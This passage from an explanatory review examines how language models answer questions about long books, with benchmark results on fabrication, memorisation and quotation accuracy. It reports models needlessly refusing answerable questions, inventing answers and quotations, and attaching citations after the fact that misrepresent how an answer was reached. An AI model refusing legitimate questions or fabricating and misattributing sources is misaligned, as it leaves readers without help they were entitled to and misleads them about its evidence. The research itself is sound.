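| DeepSeek-R1 | 128,000 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 48.8% | 53.5% | 65.9% | 2.3% |
| o1 | 200,000 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| o4-mini | 200,000 | 57.1% | 64.1% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 53.8% | 63.1% | 53.8% | 26.7% |
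| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 200,000 | 51.4% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 51.1% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 200,000 | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 1 million | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% | 0.3% |
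| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 0.3% |

Whole-text reading averaged 62.4%, against 58.0% for agentic retrieval and 51.5% for simple retrieval, but it beat agentic retrieval in only eight of the 14 rows. In five of the other six, the model broke the required layout in 12% to 31% of its whole-text answers. Those answers presumably counted as wrong. If so, o1 was right in about 75% of the whole-text answers it laid out properly, well above its 64.4% with agentic retrieval. Forgetting a layout instruction after reading 150,000 tokens is a weakness, but it doesn't misrepresent the book. So the advantage of whole-text reading was probably larger than the difference in averages, at least for books that fit in the model's context window.

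Many of the novels were too long for some models' context windows, and only 20 of the 103 were under 128,000 tokens. When Du and colleagues counted every book that didn't fit as a failure, no model with a window of 200,000 tokens or less scored above 14.5% when reading the whole text. Accuracy also fell with book length for every model with a 1-million-token window except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy held steady.

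Simple retrieval seems to have failed mainly at the search. When the three retrieved passages lacked the answer, a stronger model did not help. Strong and weak models all scored between 43.5% and 52.3% on the full set of questions, and on two thirds of the questions the models were either all right or all wrong. Agentic retrieval, which let the models search again, fixed much of the problem. Of the questions that no model could answer with simple retrieval, 72.6% were answered by at least one model with agentic retrieval.

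Karpinska and colleagues had seen the same strength and weakness with an older keyword search. Given the 50 best-matching excerpts, about 17% of an average book, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the single-sentence pairs right but only 41.4% of the pairs that needed the whole book. With just five excerpts, it correctly rejected 90% of false claims but accepted only 34% of true ones. It tended to treat anything the search had missed as absent from the book. An assistant with a poor search could easily make the same mistake when a reader asks whether an author ever discusses some subject.

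### Missing answers and wrong answers

A wrong answer is worse for a reader than no answer. Du and colleagues also reported what share of each model's attempted answers were wrong, so one can calculate how many questions it left unanswered. With simple retrieval, out of every 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 50 correctly and 11 wrongly and declined the other 39. With agentic retrieval, it answered 61 correctly and 39 wrongly and left almost none unanswered, so the extra searches added 11 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. With the whole text, it answered about 80 correctly and 20 wrongly.

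The instructions may explain much of this. In the simple setup, the researchers told models to answer "NONE" if the passages weren't enough. In the agentic setup, a model had to either search again or give a final answer, and the whole-text instructions also didn't mention declining. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been statements that the model couldn't answer. But a company that builds a book assistant also has to decide whether to tell it that it can decline, and a test that reports only accuracy would favour the version that never does.

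Du and colleagues offer a simple model of why overconfidence hurts agentic retrieval in particular. Suppose that after each search the model answers correctly with probability $a$, answers wrongly with probability $e$, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on searches, its accuracy is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-a-e)^i \, a = \frac{a}{a+e}.$$

Suppose two models keep searching until they answer, and each has a 30% chance of answering correctly after any one search. If one has a 10% chance of answering wrongly after each search and the other has a 30% chance, the first will eventually get 75% of questions right and the second 50%. The second does worse because it often stops with a wrong answer when another search might have found the right one. In a test with a single search, both would score 30%. Consistent with this, models that gave fewer wrong answers with simple retrieval tended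 to do better with agentic retrieval (a rank correlation of 0.6).

The formula greatly overestimates the scores themselves. It predicts about 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with agentic retrieval, but the actual score was 60.6%. The estimate is too high because the formula gives every search the same chance of success, while the questions still unanswered after two or three searches are mostly the hard ones.

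### Comparing a model with itself

Writing an answer key for a novel is slow, so Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, compared each model's account of a whole novel with its accounts of the separate chapters. They used 40 out-of-copyright novels, ten in each of four length bands, and seven models from early 2025. Each model had to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story. The researchers scored the similarity between the whole-novel and chapter-by-chapter results from 0 to 1.

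They concluded that no model kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. That seems too strong for the summaries, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on the shortest novels and 0.82 on the longest. Some other models' scores did fall sharply. DeepSeek V3 dropped from 0.75 to 0.30, barely above the 0.24 for two summaries paired at random.

The other two tasks are harder to interpret. On characters' locations, no model scored above 0.27 at any length. Such low scores even on novels under 32,000 tokens suggest that the task or its scoring is a problem, as well as the length of the text. On elapsed time, models did about as well with only the title and author as with the text, so that task can't measure how well they read the book.

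High agreement doesn't show that a model is faithful to the book, since a model that makes the same mistake both times gets a perfect score. A low score is more informative because two conflicting accounts of the same plot can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. A model that reads chapter 20 without the previous 19 may get the plot wrong simply because it lacks the earlier context.

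Fiction.liveBench tests models with the same questions on versions of a story that differ in length. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where writers share their work. Each story comes in several shortened versions that keep the key details, and models get a separate score at each length. The questions require inferences about the order of events and about what characters know or want. The design is sensible, but the test is very small. A score of 80% on 36 questions has a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so only large differences between models or lengths deserve much attention.

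### Scores for newer models

The NoCha team added 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024, according to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the project's page on another website. The team keeps most of the pairs private so that developers can't train on them, and has published only a sample about out-of-copyright classics. In 2025, Yu and colleagues described that sample as "largely conquered", although in their own figures GPT-4o labeled 80.2% of its claims correctly without seeing the books, compared with 97% for human readers and 50% for guessing. Models are trained on a great deal of text about the classics, so this result is hardly evidence about the private pairs on recent novels.

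Developers' own long-text results mostly come from artificial tests, which are now much harder than finding one planted sentence. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long made-up conversation contains the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. Developers now tend to quote the version with eight such "needles". Early in 2026, most models still did badly on it at full length. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists Anthropic's results at 1 million tokens as 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million.

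Anthropic has also used GraphWalks, which fills the context window with a list of links between points and asks the model to trace routes through them. Agentpedia, a blog that took its figures from Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. These models therefore still lose some accuracy on long inputs when they have to combine many scattered pieces, even when the answer involves no interpretation.

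GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly do better on NoCha than GPT-4o did in 2024. We can't infer how much better from its MRCR score, because MRCR specifies exactly which response to reproduce, while a question about a novel rarely indicates which passages matter. Models may also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on long novels in SagaScale, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did poorly on MRCR. This is only a hint, since they are different models.

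The published results for novels don't cover the newest models. The most recent models tested in the SagaScale, PRELUDE and *Too Long, Didn't Model* papers are from 2025, and SagaScale's highest score, 79.6%, belongs to a model from June of that year. Fiction.liveBench is still one of the 59 tests behind Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, but its 36 questions are too few to be strong evidence. In April 2026, Hicke and colleagues called narrative texts "strikingly underrepresented" in long-text testing.

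## Experiments that change the length, the contents or the familiarity of the text

It is often hard to tell why a model gives a wrong answer about a novel. It may have lost track of a long text, for instance, or answered from memory rather than from the text. Controlled experiments can separate such causes, but few of them use ordinary books, so they are weak evidence of how common the errors are.

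### Questions about things that aren't there

RIKER is Roig's method of generating documents from a database of made-up facts. It uses templates that vary the tone, the order of the sections and the standard clauses. No language model writes the text. Roig keeps the facts consistent across documents, so the same landlord can appear in many leases with the right tenants, and a question can span several documents. The database records what each document lacks as well as what it contains, so a program can mark every answer.

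In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used the method on 35 freely downloadable models. All of them answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 did so for 128,000 tokens (roughly the length of an average novel), and 11 for 200,000. Some questions required a fact from one document, and others a total or comparison across many. The rest were about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. These had no answer, so a model that gave a specific one had fabricated it.

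The table gives results for seven of the models. Each figure is the model's best result across four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), so results in ordinary use would probably be somewhat worse.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
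| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate in the study, while the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of them. Seven of the 35 models tested at that length had rates below 10%, compared with five of 26 at 128,000 tokens and none of 11 at 200,000.

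Only two of the seven models that stayed below 10% at the shortest length also took the longest test, and one of them, Qwen3 Next, exceeded 10% by just a quarter of a percentage point. GLM 4.5 did not take it. So the study shows that fabrication tends to rise with length, but it doesn't rule out that an open model could have stayed below 10% on the longest test.

The rise also varied widely between models. GLM 4.6 had been one of the better models, but it came to invent an answer about 70% of the time at a length it officially supports. The small Qwen3 4B rose only from 25.3% to 26.0%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the best rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for the other seven.

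As the text grew longer, accuracy fell more on questions that draw on many documents than on questions about single facts. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B still found 82% of single facts, but its accuracy on totals and comparisons had fallen to 61%, from 93% at the shortest length. If the same is true of books, an assistant should be more likely to get a question wrong when it asks how a character changes over a long novel than when it asks where she was born.

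People who build document assistants often set the temperature to zero to reduce fabrication. Roig tested four temperatures, three of them above zero, and found that the lowest fabrication rate came at one of the higher settings in 53% of comparisons. Roig took this as evidence against setting the temperature to zero. But if temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time, so the result is, if anything, weak evidence for zero.

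### Finding facts and not inventing them

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricated answers nearly 15 times as often. A program that always returns the closest match to a question shows how that can happen. It would give the right rent for any flat in the documents, but if asked about a flat that isn't there, it would give the rent for a similar one. It would therefore score 100% on finding facts and also fabricate an answer 100% of the time when the documents don't contain one.

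To avoid this, a model has to judge whether its best match is good enough and report when it isn't. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with much shorter texts. The model Phi-3 Medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages. When the researchers edited out the answers and told the model to reply "unknown" if the information was missing, it did so only 7.4% of the time.

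The seven models that fabricated least in Roig's study all found more than 90% of the facts, so good searching may well be necessary to avoid fabrication, but it isn't enough. Roig suspects that developers have to train resistance to fabrication separately, because a model's family was a better predictor of fabrication than its size. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fabricated 26.5% of the time, far more than Qwen3 Next, which is about a fifth of its size. But the study didn't vary the models' training, so this explanation is a guess from the pattern.

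There are several reasons not to apply these percentages to books. Leases have fairly standard contents, so it's clear when something is missing. That's harder to tell with a book, which may mention a subject in only half a sentence. The test documents were all in English and came from templates. The study didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which are the ones most readers use. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and nobody has yet reproduced the results with a different method. The distinction between finding facts and not inventing them seems more likely to hold for books than any of the rates.

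### Where a fact sits in a long text

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, used a text much closer to a book. They inserted made-up facts about the characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about 2 million tokens. Even a model that knew the cycle well could not have remembered these facts. The researchers asked 30 questions at a time, covering stated facts, inferences from them and things the text doesn't mention.

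The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Most were among their developers' cheaper models, and all have since been superseded. Gemini and DeepSeek found more than 98% of the stated facts and did about equally well wherever the facts were in the text. GPT-5 mini found 96% overall but only about 80% of those placed halfway through. Claude Haiku drew the right inference from facts in the middle only about half the time, and did better with those near the end.

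In a second experiment, the researchers filled each model's context window and distributed ten facts through the text in nine patterns. GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly, but none when most of them were near the middle.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "distributional collapse" and argue that scattering the evidence is a problem separate from its position. GPT-5 mini's results don't support that very well, since scattering the evidence evenly did it no harm. Claude Haiku is a better example because it got only two of ten inferences right when the facts were concentrated near the beginning and end, where position should have helped.

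However, the researchers tried each pattern only once with each prompt, and the model answered all the questions in a single response. They report a tiny probability that GPT-5 mini's drop from ten to zero was due to chance, but their calculation treats the ten answers as independent, when one muddled response could have made them all wrong. I would want to see each pattern repeated with different facts before relying on it.

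### Telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave every quiz under two sets of instructions. In the first, they asked the model for the most logical answer that followed from the text. In the second, they also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up."

The warning's effect depended on the model. Averaged over all lengths, it raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness score from 74% to 90%, but cut the share of stated facts the model found from 96% to 90%. The faithfulness score is the share of questions about absent things for which the model didn't invent an answer. The losses were much larger with the context window full. Stated facts fell from 89% to 72% and correct inferences from 88% to 68%, because the model kept replying that things were not mentioned when they were. DeepSeek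 gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point on stated facts. The warning changed almost nothing for Gemini and Claude Haiku.

The first set of instructions gave models no explicit way to decline. The second both allowed them to decline and forbade them to make things up, so permission to decline might account for most of the improvement by itself. The researchers suspect that models would lose fewer correct answers with gentler wording, but they haven't tested this.

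Adding "tell me if the book doesn't say" to a question may prevent some invented answers. But it can also make the answer "the book doesn't mention this" less reliable, as it did with GPT-5 mini.

### How refusing everything earns a perfect score

Suppose a test has 100 questions about a book, of which 70 have answers in the text and 30 don't. Assistant A refuses every question. Assistant B answers 63 of the 70 correctly and declines the other seven. Of the 30 unanswerable questions, it declines 27 and invents answers to three.

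| | Correct answers (of 70) | Correct refusals (of 30) | Faithfulness score | Right responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| Assistant B | 63 | 27 | 90% | 90% |

If a faithfulness score counts only the absence of invention, a useless assistant can get the highest score. In the Balzac experiment, when the facts were close to the middle, GPT-5 mini got none of the stated facts or inferences right but scored 100% for faithfulness, even without the warning.

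One remedy is to ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that doesn't. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its strictest score gives credit only if the model answers correctly from the first passage and declines to answer from the second. A model that always answers or always refuses therefore gets no credit.

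The tests covered 39 freely downloadable models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. On average, 34 of them answered unanswerable questions at a higher rate than they refused answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered 23% of the unanswerable questions and refused 7.5% of the answerable ones. Olmo 3 7B had the opposite problem, answering 12% of the unanswerable questions and refusing 48% of the answerable ones.

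Reasoning before answering usually made over-answering worse. Of the 12 Qwen models tested both with and without reasoning, ten answered more of the unanswerable questions when they reasoned first. For Qwen3.6 27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%. Perhaps longer reasoning makes a model more likely to settle on an answer the passage doesn't support. The passages were short and the models fairly small, so this may not hold for a leading assistant answering questions about a whole book.

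The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. As the share of unanswerable questions rose, the models invented fewer answers but needlessly refused more often. Developers and test designers therefore have to decide how many missed answers they will accept to prevent one invented answer.

### Why longer texts cause trouble

The position of a fact is the best tested of the proposed explanations. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili placed the same kind of fact at different points in the text, and accuracy changed in only two of four models, so sensitivity to position can't be a universal weakness of long-text reading.

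The evidence that length itself reduces accuracy is weaker. The same experiment kept the inserted facts and varied the amount of Balzac's text around them, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens. But the researchers made the shorter versions by summarising parts of the text, so the surrounding prose changed along with its length. In Roig's study, a longer input meant more documents, and so more names and figures similar enough to be confused. The study therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of these similar details. The distinction matters little to a reader, because a longer book also contains more of them.

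A common theory is that attention gets spread too thin. To produce each token, a model assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. In a simplified case, suppose one relevant token gets a raw score of $s$ and $n$ irrelevant tokens each get a score of 0. The relevant token's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}.$$

If that share is one half when $n$ is 32,000, it drops to about 14% when $n$ is 200,000. The formula shows only how dilution could occur, because real models have many layers and can learn to focus more sharply, and neither study measured attention.

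Both also speculate about mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Roig noticed that the two models whose accuracy held up best at 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next and Qwen3 30B, have this design. The design alone can't explain their accuracy, because Qwen3 Coder 30B has the same design and the same number of active parameters, yet it lost 21 points of accuracy and fabricated answers at least 47% of the time at that length. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili present their version as a hypothesis and say they don't know how the commercial models work inside.

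As the supplied text gets longer, models might also rely more on what they learned about its subject in training. That could matter for a well-known book, but it can't explain the decline in Roig's study, because the people and companies there didn't exist before the test.

### What models remember about books

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) measured how well GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT model knew 571 works of fiction. They took short passages that each contained a single name, removed the name and asked each model to supply it. The rest of the passage did not reveal the name. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got 0%, and always guessing "Mary" would have scored 0.6%.

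GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first *Harry Potter* book. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and about the same on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on bestsellers and 2% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. Scores were higher for books quoted on more web pages. Many of these pages were reviews, study guides and flashcards rather than copies of the book.

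GPT-4 dated books much more accurately when it was familiar with them. Given a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. It never declined to give a year. The researchers found no reliable difference between familiar and unfamiliar books when the task was to estimate how much time passes within the passage, which depends on reading it.

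Familiar books also affected answers about other books. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, the name was about four times as likely to come from a set associated with books familiar to the model as from a set associated with less familiar books.

Some models can reproduce entire books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues gave 14 models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would have only a $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$ chance of producing all 50.

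By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Given the first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. A later article by the same researchers, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), reports that the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of its pages. Most of the 200 books they tested were hardly memorised. The share for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was under 0.4% at the thresholds they reported, and they could extract nothing distinctive from books published after the model's training.

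Researchers have tried to stop models from answering from memory by changing the characters' names. *WHODUNIT* (2025) gives the suspects in detective stories the names of Harry Potter characters or Bollywood stars, and *Beyond Math* (2024) replaces names such as Sheldon and Amy with Chinese ones. Renaming may not be enough. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which another research team had changed the names, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. They report this in a footnote and don't say how often it happened. SagaScale's filter avoids the problem by discarding questions that models can answer without the book.

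### When the text contradicts what the model learned

A model chooses each token according to probabilities that depend on both the supplied text and its training. These can conflict, as in Zhang, Ye and colleagues' example of a text about the 2024 Paris Olympics, where a model's training still favours "Tokyo". A reader can't tell from the finished answer whether the text or the training had more influence.

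*FaithEval* tests whether models follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge, using about 1,000 school science questions. For each question, a model wrote a passage with invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models were told to use only the passage. According to *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews the test, they often answered from common knowledge instead. The tested models date from 2024. There may also have been some reason to distrust a passage about magnetic wood.

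Newer models still have the problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave 39 models matching sets of questions about passages with true and altered facts, and all 39 did worse with the altered facts. Gemma 4 31B's score on the strict paired measure fell from 71% to 35%, but its score for deciding when to answer fell only from 76% to 70%. So it usually detected that the passage contained an answer but often gave a different one. Those different answers most likely came from the model's memory, though the scores alone can't prove it.

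Another experiment found very little effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn lists of facts, some of them false, into prose. One judge model rated the results for false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, and a second found a difference three to four times as large, which is still small. The contrast with the question-and-answer results may arise because a model rewording facts has them all in front of it, while a model answering a question is more likely to rely on recall. If that is right, a summary of an unorthodox book may be more faithful than answers to questions about it, but nobody has tested this with books.

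Questions that apply an author's idea to something new may be harder still. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested whether models could combine an unfamiliar premise with things they already knew. The models often ignored the premise and relied only on what they knew. Simple additional training didn't reliably fix this, and often damaged the models' existing knowledge. A reader who asks what an economist's unusual theory implies about a recession could get the standard theory's answer, wrongly attributed to the economist.

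### A famous classic, an obscure book and a revised edition

No experiment has compared these three cases directly, so what follows is inference from the results above.

A model often gets the main facts of a famous classic right even without the text. Its mistakes are more likely to be about details, or to come from study guides and critics. Supplying the text helps, but the model's memory can still override it. These errors may be hard to notice because they match what people generally believe about the book.

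Models memorize little of an obscure book, so memory should interfere less when an assistant has the whole text. Without the text, the main danger is fabrication. GPT-4 gave a date for every book, including those it had barely memorized, which suggests that a model won't necessarily decline to answer when it lacks the information. The invented details may also come from better-known books of the same type.

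A revised edition can be worse than either, because the model may have learned the wrong version well. In the 1818 edition of *Frankenstein*, Elizabeth is Victor's cousin. In Mary Shelley's 1831 revision, she is an orphan his family adopts. A reader could upload the 1818 text, ask how Elizabeth and Victor are related, and get the answer from 1831. An author who withdraws a claim in a second edition faces a similar risk, especially if reviews and articles have repeated the claim for years. A model may also memorise only part of an edition. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the text of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but not the editor's foreword in the same file.

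## Whether quotations and page references match the source

A reader who gets an answer based on the wrong edition of *Frankenstein* is more likely to notice if the assistant also quotes the line it relied on. Many assistants now attach quotations or numbered references to their answers. These make the answers easier to check, but a quotation may be invented or altered, and a false claim may come with an accurate quotation.

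### Four questions about a citation

- Existence: is the quoted sentence, or the cited page, in the book at all?
- Wording: does the quotation match the book word for word?
- Support: does the passage support the claim?
- Reliance: did the model use the passage to reach its answer, or attach it afterwards?

The line "Trade follows the car" is an exact quotation from Ruth Calder's invented book, but a shopkeeper says it, so it doesn't support a claim that Calder holds that view.

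It is harder to see when an answer doesn't rely on the passage quoted to support it. Suppose a reader uploads *Frankenstein* and asks where Victor goes to university. The assistant answers "Ingolstadt" and quotes Victor: "my parents resolved that I should become a student at the university of Ingolstadt". The quotation is exact and supports the answer. But the reader can't tell whether the model used that passage to answer, or got the answer from its training and then looked for a sentence with "Ingolstadt" in it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization.

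One could test for it by changing "Ingolstadt" to "Heidelberg" throughout the file. A model that relies on the file should now answer "Heidelberg".

Answering from memory does not make the answer about Ingolstadt worse, but the reader may take the quotation as a sign that the assistant is working from the file, and then trust it on how Victor and Elizabeth are related, where the two editions differ. A model that settles on an answer before looking for a quotation may also overlook passages that support a different answer.

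### How systems attach citations

Assistants produce citations in three main ways, which prevent different errors.

| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software retrieves and numbers passages, and the model cites the numbers as it writes | References to passages that don't exist, if software checks the numbers | The model cites the wrong passage, or adds a number to an answer from memory |
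| The system selects quotations first, and the model writes around them | Invented or altered quotations, if software copies them from the file | The selection leaves out important context, or the model misstates what it quotes |
| The model writes the answer, and a search then adds references | References to passages that don't exist | The passage only resembles the claim, and it played no part in the answer |

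Wallat and colleagues point out that references added after an answer is written can't show where the answer came from. Searching for them can still be useful, because finding nothing is a reason to doubt the claim.

B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, tested a version of the quotations-first method in 2023. A program picked out important sentences from news articles, reports on cyberattacks and posts about disasters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them as a paragraph. For comparison, the same model summarised the documents directly. A search then found up to three source sentences that might support each summary sentence, and people judged whether they did. The rewritten extracts were better supported than the direct summaries on all three kinds of material. At least 74% of their sentences had full support on news and cyberattacks, and 58.9% did on disasters.

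The comparison favours the rewritten extracts, though. For the news articles, the search had to choose three sentences from an extract of about five, so it was very unlikely to choose wrongly. The judges also couldn't tell from the extract whether a sentence had lost its original meaning when the program took it out of the article.

### Whether the quotation exists and is exact

A model given only a book's title has to quote from memory. Poibeau (2024), in *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature*, asked ChatGPT for passages from French novels that mention Greek mythology, without supplying the novels. ChatGPT invented most of the passages, even when told to quote exactly. Google's NotebookLM, which works from uploaded files, made fewer errors, but in October 2024 it too began inventing passages after a few similar requests. By December it was more reliable, but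 it sometimes reported that a text contained no examples when there were some. Poibeau gives no counts for either tool.

An assistant may not copy a text exactly even when it has been given the text. When Poibeau asked ChatGPT to tag the mythological names in a passage from Proust, it sometimes altered the passage, such as by changing "Calypso" to "île de Calypso" to match an earlier mention.

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. In September 2024, they gave Microsoft Copilot five sets of documents from published health research and asked for themes with supporting quotations. They then searched the documents for each quotation, whole and in parts. On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5% of its quotations and altered the wording of another 6.5%. In the original researchers' published papers, the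 figures were 14.8% and 6.2%.

The figure for the human researchers is probably too high, because only 15 of one study's 54 interviews were available to check against. Copilot's results varied widely between the five sets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points. Copilot also took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages, although some sets ran to more than 150 pages, so it may not have read the rest.

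More recent results are much better. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a tool based on ChatGPT on the transcript of a group discussion. Each model had to give exact quotations with their segment numbers. When the models devised their own themes, only 1.2% of the quoted segments were missing from the transcript or failed to support the theme. That figure excludes partial matches, and the researchers still found the overall error rate high enough to require human checking.

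The transcript had 12,172 words, about an eighth of an average novel. Hill and colleagues used newer models, a shorter text and stricter instructions than the Copilot study, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a reply to the Copilot study, describes a sample of 21 quotations from another AI analysis, all of which were in the data word for word. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 13% of the quotations had been invented, a sample of 21 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

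*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about research papers. A program looked for each quotation in the paper's text, ignoring differences such as hyphens at line breaks. It found 84.5% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model on this measure, 83.4% from GPT-5.4, 80.9% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% from GPT-OSS-120B. A Gemini model rated the factual accuracy of the answers between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. Answers can therefore be rated nearly perfect for accuracy even when more than 15% of their quotations fail the check.

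Not all the missing quotations were invented. Some models read the original PDF, while the program searched text extracted from it, which may have been garbled. The program also rejected light paraphrases, and no independent reader separated these from fabrications. Models scored 48% to 87% on trick questions, such as one about a placebo group in a study that had none. The score is the share of cases in which a model either declined to answer or gave only quotations the program could find. The published scores are consistent with a set of just 23 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

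Wording can also be scored by degree. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses a measure that divides a text into overlapping strings of 25 characters:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{strings that also appear in the source}}{\text{all strings in the quotation}}$$

A quotation of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping strings of 25 characters. Changing one letter near the middle stops 25 of them from matching the source, so the score drops to about 67%. Deleting the word "not" from the middle gives about the same score, although it may reverse the meaning. The measure can detect an altered quotation, but someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

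AI systems can also invent page references. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a question-answering system that cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. The experts testing such systems rarely noticed false bibliographic details, and one noticed only because the system got that expert's own name wrong. They caught more once they had a list of errors to look for.

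Page numbers are even less dependable for books, since they differ between editions and many ebook files have none. A model can't work out the hardback page from such a file, so searching for a few of the quoted words is usually a better way to check a quotation.

### Whether the passage supports the claim

ALCE, a 2023 test, had models cite short passages as they answered. In 2024, the LongCite project extended this to long documents with LongBench-Cite, a test that favours citations of individual sentences because people can check them quickly.

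*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single sentence is often too little to cite. The researchers gave four freely downloadable models 585 questions from LongBench-Cite, with documents of up to 63,000 words. The models always saw the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. The researchers compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text, so that longer chunks wouldn't score better just by supplying more evidence.

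Another model judged the citations. Precision $P$ is the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information. Recall $R$ is 1 if the cited chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The final score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

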